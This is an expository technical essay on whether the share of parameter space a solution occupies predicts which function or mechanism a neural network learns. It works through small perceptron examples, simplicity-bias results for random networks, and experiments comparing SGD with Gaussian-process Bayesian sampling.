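# Parameter-space volume as a predictor of the algorithm a neural network learns

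## The volume argument and the terms it needs

The volume argument is an account of why a neural network learns one solution to a task when many others would fit its training data equally well. On this account, training reaches each solution roughly in proportion to its share of the network's parameter space, so it often finds large solutions and almost never finds small ones. Most of the literature uses the argument to explain generalization, the ability of a trained network to perform well on inputs it was not trained on. If the account is right, measuring these shares could also make it possible to predict what a network will learn. Writers on AI alignment have used that idea when estimating how likely training is to produce a scheming model.

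### A network with three weights

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by multiplying, adding and applying simple nonlinear steps. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its weights, or parameters, and training consists of adjusting them. Modern language models have billions of weights, but three are enough to state the volume argument. Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1. From its weights x, y and z it computes a score

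s = xa + yb + z

and it outputs 1 if the score is positive and 0 otherwise.

The network is trained on two examples. The input (0,0) should produce 0, and the input (1,1) should produce 1. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on these examples. A standard choice is the logistic loss, which is the average over all examples of log(1 + e^(−s)) when the label is 1 and log(1 + e^s) when the label is 0. Training begins at a random setting of the weights, called the initialization. In this example, each weight is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version in common use, estimates the slope at each step from a small random batch of examples.

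The two examples don't specify the outputs for (1,0) and (0,1), so four functions fit the data perfectly: AND (output 1 only if both inputs are 1), OR (output 1 if at least one is), "copy a" and "copy b". An overparameterized network, which has more weights than it needs to fit its training set, is usually in the same position. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) explains that many weight settings fit the data and only some of them generalize, yet gradient descent tends to find those that do.

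### From weights to functions

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) provides the terms for counting such solutions. The parameter-function map M takes each setting θ of the weights to the function the network computes with those weights. A function here is only the outputs on a stated set of inputs. In the small network, that set is all four inputs. In the paper, it is the training images plus a limited test set, so two networks that agree on those images count as computing the same function even if they differ on other inputs.

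If p(θ) is the initialization distribution, the prior probability of a function f is

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

where the bracket is 1 if the weights θ give f and 0 if they do not. P(f) is the chance that a freshly initialized, untrained network already computes f. For the small network one can work it out by hand. To get AND, write z = −w with w between 0 and 1. The weights must then satisfy x < w, y < w and x + y > w, which is a triangle of area w²/2. Adding up the triangles over all w gives 1/6, and dividing by the volume of the whole cube, 8, gives 1/48. A commenter, drocta, did this sum under the essay *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* and got 1/48 for AND, 2/48 for OR and 13/48 for the function that always outputs 1. The same integrals give 13/48 for "always 0", 1/48 for the negation of AND, and 2/48 for each of the nine other functions within the network's reach. (Exclusive-or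 and its negation are out of reach for a single unit.) So two functions out of fourteen take up more than half the cube. Drocta found this surprising, since the constant functions need four inequalities to pin them down and most of the others need only three.

Conditioning on the training set S gives the posterior:

P(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

With noise-free labels, P(S|f) is 1 if f fits every example and 0 otherwise, so P(S) is the total prior probability of the functions that fit. In the small network P(S) is 7/48, so AND has posterior probability 1/7 and the other three functions that fit have 2/7 each. Conditioning on the data removes some functions but keeps the ratios among the rest the same. Had both labels been 1, "always 1" would have had posterior probability 13/17.

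Drawing weights at random until a setting fits the data, then keeping that setting, samples exactly from this posterior, but is too slow to use on large networks. Alexander and colleagues call this procedure Guess and Check, and they define the volume of a collection of weight settings as its probability under the posterior.

The definition needs some such distribution. Multiplying all three weights of the small network by ten doesn't change the function it computes, so each function's region extends to infinity and its raw volume is infinite. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, note the same problem in deep networks, where scaling one layer up and the next one down leaves the function unchanged. The initialization distribution makes the volumes finite, but they then depend on its shape. Sampling from a ball would give the corners of the cube less weight and change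 the fractions above.

### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Many weight settings fit the training data equally well, and they fall into different solutions.
2. Under the initialization distribution, those solutions take up unequal shares of weight space, sometimes unequal by many orders of magnitude.
3. Gradient descent ends at each fitting solution with a probability roughly proportional to its share.
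4. Training will therefore end at larger solutions more often than at smaller ones.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Premise 2 concerns the architecture and the initialization, so one can check it without training anything. The essay *My impression of singular learning theory* explains this premise by analogy with thermodynamics. Weight settings are like microstates and functions are like macrostates, so a function that many settings produce is like a macrostate with high entropy. Untrained networks do seem to favour simple functions heavily. Premise 3 is the volume hypothesis itself. The argument's success depends on this premise, because an optimizer follows slopes and there is no obvious reason why it should find functions with larger volumes more often.

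Explaining generalization requires the further premise that the large solutions are the ones that generalize. Fan and colleagues treat this premise separately and call it the flat minima hypothesis. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, build generalization into the definition, so their hypothesis is about how much of the zero-training-error region has low test error. They then object that volume, as a foundational explanation, is "either tautological or ill-defined", since whether a solution generalizes well depends on the test distribution and cannot be determined from the training set. The objection is fair against the version with generalization built in, but it does not apply to premise 3, which does not involve test data.

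Fan and colleagues caution that a solution's volume depends on what counts as one solution. A single region of low loss may be small, but many similar regions can add up to a large total, so a measurement around one trained network can miss most of the relevant volume.

### Low-loss volume and basin of attraction

The literature uses similar names for two different concepts. The low-loss volume of a solution is the share of weight space, under the initialization distribution, where the network already implements that solution and fits the data. A solution's basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which training reaches that solution. Mingard and colleagues call these the "basin volume" and the "basin of attraction".

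The small network is simple enough to compare them exactly. Only the example (1,1) changes x and y, and it changes both equally, so x − y stays constant during training. The scores on the two unseen inputs are x + z and y + z. With small gradient steps, the sum of these scores converges to log 2, about 0.69, from any starting point. If x and y started less than 0.69 apart, both unseen scores end up positive and the network computes OR. If x started more than 0.69 above y, the network copies a, and if y started more than 0.69 above x, it copies b. The two scores can't both end up negative, so training run for long enough never yields AND.

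| Function | Output on (1,0) | Output on (0,1) | Share of low-loss volume | Share of starting weights that end there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 14% | 0% |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 29% | 57% |
| Copy a | 1 | 0 | 29% | 21% |
| Copy b | 0 | 1 | 29% | 21% |

The last column depends on when training stops. Mingard and colleagues define the optimizer's probability of finding f by stopping training after the first pass through the data that leaves no errors. Under that rule, training can still end at AND, because a run that starts in AND's region has no errors to correct.

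The chance that training ends at a solution is, by definition, the size of that solution's basin of attraction (with SGD, averaged over the random batches). Saying that gradient descent favours solutions with large basins is therefore a tautology. The volume hypothesis has content only as a claim about low-loss volume, which can be defined without mentioning the optimizer. It predicts that a solution's low-loss volume will roughly agree with the size of its basin.

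Mingard and colleagues argue heuristically that if low-loss volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, any distortions the optimizer adds are unlikely to change the ranking. The essay *Broad Basins and Data Compression* relies on a similar expectation, that low-loss regions with more dimensions have larger "attractor wells" around them. Neither argument is a proof. By the same heuristic, the small network is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because its four volumes differ by at most a factor of two and the optimizer's distortions could easily change their ranking.

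The rival view is path dependence, the idea that what a network learns early shapes what it can learn later. If this is right, then according to *path dependence in ml inductive biases*, predicting the outcome requires reasoning about the order of learning, and a static measure of the finished network, such as volume, is not enough.

### Versions of the volume hypothesis

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, set out several answers to how closely training must track volume. In the strong, or Bayesian, version, training samples weights from the posterior, with density proportional to ρ(θ)e^(−L(θ)), where ρ is the prior and L is the loss. Two weight settings with the same prior density and loss would then be equally likely, so between solutions that match on both, the one that fills more of weight space would be more likely.

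Scherlis and Belrose think this version is probably false for real networks because of how gradient descent behaves near a minimum. The loss there is roughly a bowl that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. Gradient descent shrinks the initial spread of weights along a direction of curvature h by a factor of e^(−ht) after time t. The spread therefore shrinks exponentially faster in steep directions than in shallow ones, and the resulting distribution does not have the shape of the posterior. Adding random noise of equal strength in every direction would correct the shape, given unrealistically long training. SGD's noise does not correct it because it is stronger in the steep directions.

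Scherlis and Belrose's between-basin version makes no claim about how probability is distributed within each basin. It requires only that the total probability of ending in a low-loss region be proportional to the prior measure of the neighbourhood around it. They define a neighbourhood as a connected patch of low loss around a trained network, and under that definition the claim could be false. They also use "basin" for everything that flows towards such a patch. If the measure is taken over the basin instead, the claim is close to true by definition.

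A further version splits the odds between two low-loss regions A and B into two terms:

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log (volume ratio) + log (density ratio)

The density ratio measures how much more densely training results fall in one region than in the other. Under the strong version, the logarithm of this ratio is zero. The weaker claim, which Scherlis and Belrose consider reasonable for suitable regions, is that the volume term is still larger than this logarithm at the end of training. The weaker claim also fails for the small network. OR and "copy a" have equal volumes, so the volume term doesn't explain why gradient descent learns OR about 2.7 times as often.

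Later theory has moved towards a corrected form of the strong version. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker model long SGD runs as diffusion through a porous material. They show that the local steady state, where one exists, is a tempered posterior adjusted for how accessible each region is. Accessibility depends on the route to a region, so on this theory volume alone does not determine which algorithm the network learns.

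### Functions, mechanisms and circuits

So far a solution has meant a function. The internal algorithm a network uses to compute its function is its mechanism. Suppose the small network had a hidden layer, a row of intermediate units between input and output. It could compute OR with three units that each recognize one of the pairs (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), in effect a lookup table. It could also use a single unit that adds the inputs and checks whether the sum exceeds one half. Both mechanisms give the same output on every possible input. Breaking one unit of the lookup table changes a single answer, while changing the adding unit can alter several answers together. A circuit is the particular set of units and weights that carries out a mechanism.

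P(f) doesn't distinguish these two mechanisms, since it adds up all the weights that produce OR, whichever mechanism they use. To predict mechanisms, the volume argument has to measure the volume of each one separately. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) gives some reason to think it can. The paper studies the codes of Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer program, and allows random errors in reading each entry of a code. This places programs in a continuous space like that of network weights. Two programs with identical outputs can tolerate errors in different places, which gives them different amounts of low-loss volume around them, and a Bayesian posterior can assign more probability to one than the other. For a machine that checks whether a string contains the letter A, only four of the thirty directions in which its code can vary affect the loss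 to second order.

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) quantifies the lookup-table comparison for modular addition, which is addition on a clock face with p hours. A lookup table permits p²(p − 1) independent small changes to its predictions, while a single shared rule permits p − 1, so with p = 5 the counts are 100 and 4. For these idealized families, the local learning coefficient is half the count. This coefficient measures how fast low-loss volume shrinks as the tolerance on the loss tightens. The shared rule has the smaller coefficient, so it keeps far more of its volume.

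The gap depends on which weight changes one allows. If the weights around the shared rule can also vary in ways that alter each answer separately, the rule's count rises to that of the lookup table. Ordinary networks often permit such changes, and Lžičař does not offer the count as a prediction of what training will find. One can test whether a weight setting computes OR by running it on the four possible inputs, but there is no comparable test for whether it does so by lookup or by adding. Without one, nobody can determine which weight settings to include in a mechanism's volume.

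In the concrete cases, volume can predict which of several equal-loss algorithms a network will implement only if the algorithms have measurably different low-loss volumes. Gradient descent must also favor the algorithm with the larger volume, even when the learning rate, weight decay or order of learning favors another.

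## Random networks and small Boolean functions

One can test premise 2, that solutions take up unequal shares of weight space, by drawing the weights at random many times and counting how often each function appears. If the shares were equal, every function the network can express would appear about equally often. The simplest counterexample can be shown with a circle.

### A perceptron with two inputs

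Without the constant z, the three-weight network outputs 1 when xa + yb is positive and 0 otherwise. A single unit of this kind is a perceptron, and z is its threshold term. The literature also calls z a "bias", which is unrelated to a bias towards some functions over others. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change any output, so only the direction of the pair (x, y) matters. We assume that this direction is uniform on the circle, as it is when both weights come from the same Gaussian centred on zero.

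The input (0,0) always scores zero, so its output is 0. The output is 1 on (1,0) when x > 0, on (0,1) when y > 0, and on (1,1) when x + y > 0. These three conditions cut the circle into six sectors, with one function in each.

| Direction of (x, y) | Function | Inputs that give 1 | Number of ones | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 90° | OR | (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | 3 | 1/4 |
| 90° to 135° | Copy b | (0,1), (1,1) | 2 | 1/8 |
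| 135° to 180° | b and not a | (0,1) | 1 | 1/8 |
| 180° to 270° | Always 0 | none | 0 | 1/4 |
| 270° to 315° | a and not b | (1,0) | 1 | 1/8 |
| 315° to 360° | Copy a | (1,0), (1,1) | 2 | 1/8 |

The probabilities of outputting 0, 1, 2 or 3 ones are therefore 1/4 each. "Always 0" is the only function that outputs no 1s, and OR is the only one that outputs three, so each has probability 1/4. Two functions output one 1 and share a total probability of 1/4, as do the two functions that output two 1s.

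Each count of ones has probability one quarter under any distribution that makes the four sign patterns equally likely for any given sizes of the weights, not only on the circle. When x is larger in size than y, two positive weights give three ones, a positive x with a negative y gives two, a negative x with a positive y gives one, and two negative weights give none. When y is larger, the middle two cases swap, so the four sign patterns still give four different counts.

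Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, proved the general case by the same route. For a perceptron with n binary inputs, no threshold term, and weights whose distribution is symmetric under flipping any sign, the number of ones T satisfies

P(T = t) = 2^(−n) for t = 0, 1, …, 2^n − 1

The average probability of a single function with t ones is the total probability of getting t ones divided by the number of such functions the perceptron can express. It can express one function with no ones and n with exactly one, but far more with an intermediate number. With seven inputs, the perceptron computes "always 0" with probability 1/128, whereas a function picked uniformly at random from all 2^128 Boolean functions would be "always 0" with probability 2^(−128).

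The theorem concerns only the balance of ones and zeros, which the paper measures as entropy. Random sampling also produced some functions more often than others with the same balance. Of the seven-input functions with exactly 64 ones, the seven most common were those that copy a single input. Unlike the theorem's result, these differences in frequency change with the shape of the weight distribution.

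A widely varying threshold term also pushes the perceptron towards the two constant functions, because a large positive or negative threshold overrides every input. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, each extra layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, lowers the average entropy further. But if the inputs are coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, a perceptron without a threshold gives opposite inputs scores of opposite sign, so it outputs 1 on exactly half its inputs and cannot produce a constant function. Mingard and colleagues treat this as an isolated exception, since adding hidden layers or a threshold term restores the usual bias towards low entropy.

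### Seven inputs and two hidden layers

A perceptron can express only a small fraction of the Boolean functions, so its bias toward some of them might come from that limit. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, studied a network with seven Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one Boolean output. They checked that it could express almost all of the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. They then sampled up to 10^10 random weight settings from Gaussian and uniform distributions of several widths and counted how often each function appeared.

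Some functions appeared again and again. Ranked from most to least common, their frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which the function of rank r has probability

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2^128)

This formula has no adjustable parameters. It gives the top-ranked function a probability of about 1 in 89 and implies that P(f) ranges over about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since a sample of 10^10 settings can't measure probabilities much below 10^(−10). The choice of weight distribution had very little effect on the curve.

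Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 bits, listing its outputs with the inputs in numerical order, and computed the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity. The underlying compression algorithm adds each new pattern it finds in the string to a dictionary, so repetitive strings need fewer entries than irregular ones. In a sample of 10^8 parameter settings, every function with high probability had low complexity. They left out functions that appeared only once, because their true probability could be far below the 10^(−8) that a single appearance suggests.

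Lempel-Ziv complexity depends on the order in which one lists the inputs, and that order is not a property of the function. But the pattern also held for other measures, including the size of the smallest Boolean formula for the function and how sensitive its output is to flipped inputs.

### Why common functions should be simple

An argument from algorithmic information theory gives a reason to expect this pattern. The theory measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that prints it, its Kolmogorov complexity K. Suppose a simple procedure turns random inputs into outputs, and the output x appears with probability P(x). Anyone who knows the procedure can give short codewords to likely outputs and long ones to unlikely outputs, much as Morse code does for letters. The codeword for x then takes about log₂(1/P(x)) bits. A program made of the procedure plus the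 codeword prints x, so K(x) can exceed log₂(1/P(x)) by at most a constant c. Rearranging gives

P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c)

For a neural network, the random inputs are the weights and the output is the function's truth table. Filling in the weights and running the network on every Boolean input takes only a short description, even when the resulting table needs a long one.

No algorithm can compute K for every string. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore used a practical version that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived:

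P(f) ≤ 2^(−a K̃(f) + b)

Here K̃ is a computable stand-in such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network and the stand-in but not on f. The upper bound on P(f) falls exponentially as complexity rises.

The original inequality is only an upper bound. It implies that any function much more common than average must be simple, but it doesn't establish that networks have any bias, because a procedure that produced all 2^128 functions equally often would also satisfy it. The perceptron theorem does prove that a bias exists.

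The bound also allows simple functions to be rare. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a five-input function whose outputs form the string 1001 repeated eight times. The function outputs 1 exactly when the last two inputs agree, so it is the negation of two-input parity. Although it is very simple, it never appeared in 10^8 random samples. The paper cites an argument that simple but rare functions make up only a small part of the total probability. Even so, knowing that a particular function is simple isn't enough to predict whether a network will learn it.

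The practical bound uses Lempel-Ziv complexity in place of Kolmogorov complexity. The digits of π have low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print them, but their Lempel-Ziv complexity is high. The bound therefore assumes that the network rarely produces pseudorandom truth tables, a condition that Valle Pérez and colleagues consider the least well understood of those it requires. The proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only outputs complex enough for the constants to be negligible. A 128-bit table is short by that standard, and nobody has fully explained why the bound works so well for tables of that size.

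### Weakening the preference

All these networks were biased toward simple functions, which made it hard to tell whether that bias or something else about them explained how well they generalized. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the bias. They replaced ReLU with tanh, which maps any number to the range from −1 to 1, in a network with seven inputs and ten hidden layers of 40 units. They then raised the standard deviation of the initial weights, σ_w, from 1 to 8. Large weights put a deep tanh network into a chaotic regime, in which the internal signals from two similar inputs diverge from layer to layer.

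At σ_w = 1, the distribution of functions resembled that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8, the bias toward simple functions was weaker. This network mostly produced complex functions, even though the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more probable than the average function.

The explanation is that the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function's probability falls as 2^(−K), the two trends cancel and the network is about equally likely to produce a function of any complexity, which is nearly what happened at σ_w = 1. If the probability falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), complex functions become more likely as a group. Raising the complexity by 50 bits then gives 2^50 times as many functions, each 2^45 times less likely, so together they are 32 times more likely.

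The preference vanishes in the extreme case. Mingard and colleagues show in the 2023 version that all truth tables become equally likely for infinitely wide and deep tanh networks as the weights grow. *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines* (2020) reports the same limit for deep networks whose units output only a sign and have no threshold terms. Practitioners avoid the architectures and weight scales at which random weights give random functions.

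The change also appeared in trained networks. Mingard and colleagues trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. Such a training set is consistent with 2^64 functions. On simple targets, the σ_w = 8 network generalized much worse. It typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the σ_w = 1 network learned simpler ones. Both networks did badly on very complex targets. This is better evidence than a correlation across similar networks, but σ_w is not a clean control because larger initial weights also change the slopes that gradient descent follows. How closely training tracks P(f) is a separate question.

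### The role of the activation function

Each unit applies a nonlinear function, such as ReLU or tanh, called its activation function. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared many activation functions in untrained networks with real-valued inputs. They evaluated each random network on a regular grid of points, which gives a greyscale image when there are two inputs, and scored its complexity in three ways. The first score measured how much of the image consisted of high-frequency waves, the second measured how much consisted of high-order polynomials, and the third measured Lempel-Ziv compressibility.

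Nearly all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity, and multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised it. Width had no effect. Teney and colleagues conclude that the bias toward simplicity comes from particular popular components and is not inherent in neural networks. They also built a network with no bias toward any frequency. With random weights, it computes functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but it is useless in practice.

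One experiment by Teney and colleagues comes close to testing which equal-loss solution a network learns. Each training image showed a handwritten digit beside a band of colour, and the label rose with both the digit's value and the colour's intensity. A network could fit the labels using either the digit or the colour, and the colour gave the simpler rule. The experiment multiplied the input to every activation function by a constant. A larger constant makes tanh, Gaussian and sine networks more complex at initialization without changing the weights. With a small constant, the trained networks relied on the colour. With an intermediate constant, they learned the digit more easily, but with larger constants their accuracy on the digit fell again.

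The same adjustment helped networks predict whether a sum of integers, modulo M, fell in the lower half of its range. ReLU networks fitted the training data for M = 10, 7 and 4 but generalized only for M = 10, where the pattern varies most slowly. Some of the non-ReLU networks solved all three versions with a well-chosen constant. Others failed even after tuning, so matching the complexity of the target is not sufficient. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) later used an algorithm to learn the activation function for each task. The learned functions were close to ReLU for images, but functions that favour more complexity worked better on tabular data and several other kinds of task.

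EleutherAI, the research group behind Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimates, could not reproduce the findings about untrained networks using a different measure, the volume of the region around a random weight setting in which the network's outputs barely change. If more complex functions have less volume, that region should shrink as depth and weight size increase, but it didn't. This result counts against using such a local estimate in place of P(f), but it does not contradict the complexity scores, because P(f) adds up every region that produces a function and this method measures only the surroundings of one point.

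### Simple tables and simple computations

In all these experiments, "simple" describes a function's outputs. Lempel-Ziv complexity depends only on a string of 128 bits, and the frequency scores depend only on a grid of numbers. Neither the string nor the grid contains information about the hidden units, so a lookup table and a shared rule that give the same outputs have the same complexity score and the same P(f).

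Kolmogorov complexity also describes the function rather than the mechanism, even though its definition refers to a program. It is the length of the shortest program that prints the function's truth table, and the network need not be running anything like that program. The bound limits the combined volume of all the mechanisms that compute a function, but not how that volume is divided among them.

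## Gradient descent compared with Bayesian sampling

Random sampling measures how often untrained networks compute each function. Testing whether training follows those frequencies requires training the same network many times and counting the functions it learns. Mingard and colleagues did this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, released in 2020 and published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2021. They concluded that SGD behaves almost like a Bayesian sampler.

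### What counts as one function

All the tasks had two classes. With MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network had to tell even digits from odd ones. Each experiment used a fixed training set of 10,000 images and a fixed test set of 100 others. Once a network classified every training image correctly, the researchers recorded its answers on the test images as a string of 100 zeros and ones, and treated that string as the network's function.

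This definition doesn't use the correct test labels. The test images serve only to sort the trained networks into groups, as co-author Joar Skalse explained in the comments on the LessWrong post *why neural networks generalise*. The grouping is coarse, but it still allows 2^100 functions, or about 10^30. A finer grouping was impractical because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of networks to train.

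Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, used the same set sizes. The other two tasks used film reviews from IMDb (45,000 for training and 50 for testing) and radar returns from the ionosphere (301 for training and 50 for testing).

### Counting what training finds

The procedure for the optimizer's side of the comparison is simple.

1. Draw the starting weights at random from a truncated Gaussian.
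2. Train until the first pass through the data after which the network makes no training errors. Discard the run if it never gets there.
3. Record the string of test labels.
4. Repeat, usually between 10,000 and a million times.

The researchers estimated P_SGD(f|S), the probability that SGD learns f from the training set S, as the share of runs that ended at f. Their main network was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. They also trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image, and an LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time.

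### Estimating the posterior with a Gaussian process

Mingard and colleagues compared gradient descent with the Bayesian posterior, P_B(f|S). Drawing random weights until one setting fits 10,000 images is infeasible, so they replaced the network with an infinitely wide one, whose posterior is easier to calculate.

Each output of a very wide random network is a sum of many small, independent contributions from its hidden units, so the outputs on several images follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions with this property. A formula k(x, x′), which depends on the architecture and the weight scale, gives the covariance between the outputs on any two images x and x′. When this covariance is high, a random network usually gives the two images similar outputs.

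Conditioning on the training labels is then ordinary algebra. Write K for the covariances among training images, K_* for those between training and test images, K_** for those among test images, and y for the labels, coded as −1 and 1. With a small noise variance s² (0.002 in the paper), the outputs on the test images are Gaussian with

mean = K_*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

covariance = K_** − K_*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ K_*

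The researchers drew 100 test outputs from this distribution and converted them to a single string, with 1 for each positive value and 0 for the rest. They repeated this up to ten million times to estimate P_B(f|S).

This calculation suits networks trained with mean squared error, a loss that pushes outputs towards −1 or 1. It differs slightly from Bayesian sampling as defined earlier, which keeps any weights that give the right labels. In an example with one training image labelled 1 and one test image, the two outputs have unit variances and a correlation of 0.9. The test image also gets label 1 with probability 98% if the training output has to equal 1, but 86% if the training output only has to be positive. Mingard and colleagues believe the difference is small in their experiments.

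For the more common cross-entropy loss (the general form of the logistic loss), they required only the right labels, so the posterior is P(f) divided by P(S), as in the three-weight network. Both terms are probabilities of a pattern of signs under a Gaussian with thousands of dimensions, and neither has a closed formula. The researchers estimated them with expectation propagation, which replaces a distribution that is hard to compute with by a fitted Gaussian. Expectation propagation tends to underestimate the probabilities, so they scaled its estimates to sum to 1. The scaling constant was 3.59 for the fully connected network on MNIST, 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the LSTM. Scaling preserves the ratios between the functions' probabilities, but it means that the cross-entropy results test only relative probabilities.

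### How close the match was

The cleanest comparison used the fully connected network on MNIST, plain SGD and mean squared error, with a million samples from each method. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. A shared function's probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample. The trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and the Gaussian process 1.61%.

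Fewer than 170,000 of the 10^30 possible strings contain three or fewer errors. A learner with no preference among the functions that fit the training data would get about half the test images wrong, so gradient descent and Bayesian sampling are both heavily biased towards the same tiny set.

The match extended to other architectures. On Fashion-MNIST, a convolutional network with max-pooling (which keeps only the strongest response in each patch) and the Gaussian process both produced one particular function more than 99% of the time. Adding max-pooling raised the probability of the best function found, both in training and in the Bayesian estimate. The correlation also held for Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop, four variants of SGD that adapt the step size for each weight.

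The observed match between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling covers at most five orders of magnitude in probability, because the comparison used a million training runs and left out functions that turned up fewer than ten times. The abstract reports that P_B varies over hundreds of orders of magnitude, but the researchers got the very small values by making up strings with many errors and calculating their P_B. No training run produced such functions. Mingard and colleagues describe the match beyond the observed range as conjecture.

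The 913 functions are also not 913 separate confirmations. Errors on different MNIST images were nearly independent, so one can predict a function's probability by multiplying the error rates on single images. A few hard images cause most of the errors. If SGD and the Gaussian process agree on how often they misclassify each of those images, they will almost automatically agree on the combinations.

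### Where the match was poor

The table shows how much of each method's total went to functions that both methods found. All four rows use mean squared error.

| Network and data | Optimizer | Test error, trained / Bayesian | Shared functions' share of training runs | Shared functions' share of Bayesian draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | SGD | 1.88% / 1.61% | 97.7% | 99.96% |
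| LSTM, film reviews | Adadelta | 5.22% / 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Fully connected, ionosphere | Adam | 4.59% / 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| Fully connected, MNIST with 20% random labels | SGD | 13.4% / 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

Small samples explain part of the LSTM's result, since the comparison had only 2,200 training runs and 26,000 Bayesian draws. When many functions have similar low probabilities, two small samples will each contain functions that the other lacks, even if they come from the same distribution. In the ionosphere row, by contrast, Adam almost always produced functions that the Gaussian process also produced, but it missed functions that together made up more than half of the Bayesian draws.

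Less training data also weakened the match. With 1,000 MNIST images instead of 10,000, the functions that the Gaussian process found made up only about 40% of what Adagrad learned. With more data, the posterior puts more weight on functions with few errors, and the correlation becomes stronger.

### Batch size, learning rate and longer training

The Gaussian process gives one prediction per architecture and dataset, whatever the optimizer, so the volume estimate can't account for differences between optimizers. On MNIST with cross-entropy loss and batches of 128 images, the average test errors were as follows.

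| Optimizer | Stopped at the first perfect fit | After 64 passes with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Adagrad | 2.63% | 2.19% |
| Adam | 2.20% | 1.73% |
| Adadelta | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| RMSprop | 1.02% | 1.01% |

RMSprop made less than half as many errors as Adam because it more often found a few functions with low error. Batch size mattered about as much as the choice of optimizer. Adam's error was 1.13% with batches of 32, and its distribution of functions looked very similar to that of RMSprop with batches of 128. Adam's error rose to 2.67% with batches of 512, and quadrupling the learning rate lowered it to 2.14%.

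*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out a theory that would explain this trade-off. Suppose that the batches are small compared with the training set, that SGD draws them uniformly, and that the gradient noise changes slowly from one weight setting to the next. With small steps, SGD then approximates a process whose long-run distribution is a tempered posterior, meaning one that weights the data more or less heavily than Bayes' rule would. Its temperature is

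T ∝ η / (nB)

where η is the learning rate, n the number of training examples and B the batch size. Batches of 512 with a quadrupled learning rate have the same temperature as batches of 128 with the normal one. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments these two settings had errors of 2.14% and 2.20%, and their most common functions had very similar probabilities. But the formula is for SGD and the experiments used Adam. With mean squared error the trend also reversed, so that larger batches generalized better, and temperature alone doesn't explain why the loss function should matter in that way.

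Training for longer brought the cross-entropy results closer to the Bayesian estimate and reduced the scatter around it. In the discussion of *why neural networks generalise*, readers worried that SGD, which stops at the edge of the region with no training errors, would differ more from random sampling of the whole region once it moved inside. One commenter predicted that extra training would make functions with low Bayesian probability more common, and Skalse cited these experiments in reply. Random samples also fall mostly near the edge, because most of the volume lies there in a space with so many dimensions.

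### When a large bias is large enough

Mingard and colleagues expect gradient descent to match Bayesian sampling because differences in volume are so large that the optimizer's distortions hardly matter. They compare this heuristic to findings about RNA, where evolution tends to reach the shapes that the most genetic sequences produce, because random mutation finds those shapes first. They prefer this comparison to analogies with statistical physics, which usually require a system to run until its state no longer depends on where it started, whereas most of their training runs stopped as soon as the network fitted the data.

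A little algebra turns the heuristic into something one can test. Let d(f) = P_SGD(f|S) / P_B(f|S), the factor by which training over-represents a function. For any two functions f and g,

P_SGD(f|S) / P_SGD(g|S) = [P_B(f|S) / P_B(g|S)] × [d(f) / d(g)]

If d always lies between 1/10 and 10, roughly the spread on MNIST, the last factor lies between 1/100 and 100. A function with more than 100 times the volume of another will then be the more common result of training. Below that ratio, the optimizer can reverse the order. If d always lies between 1/2 and 2, a volume ratio above four is enough.

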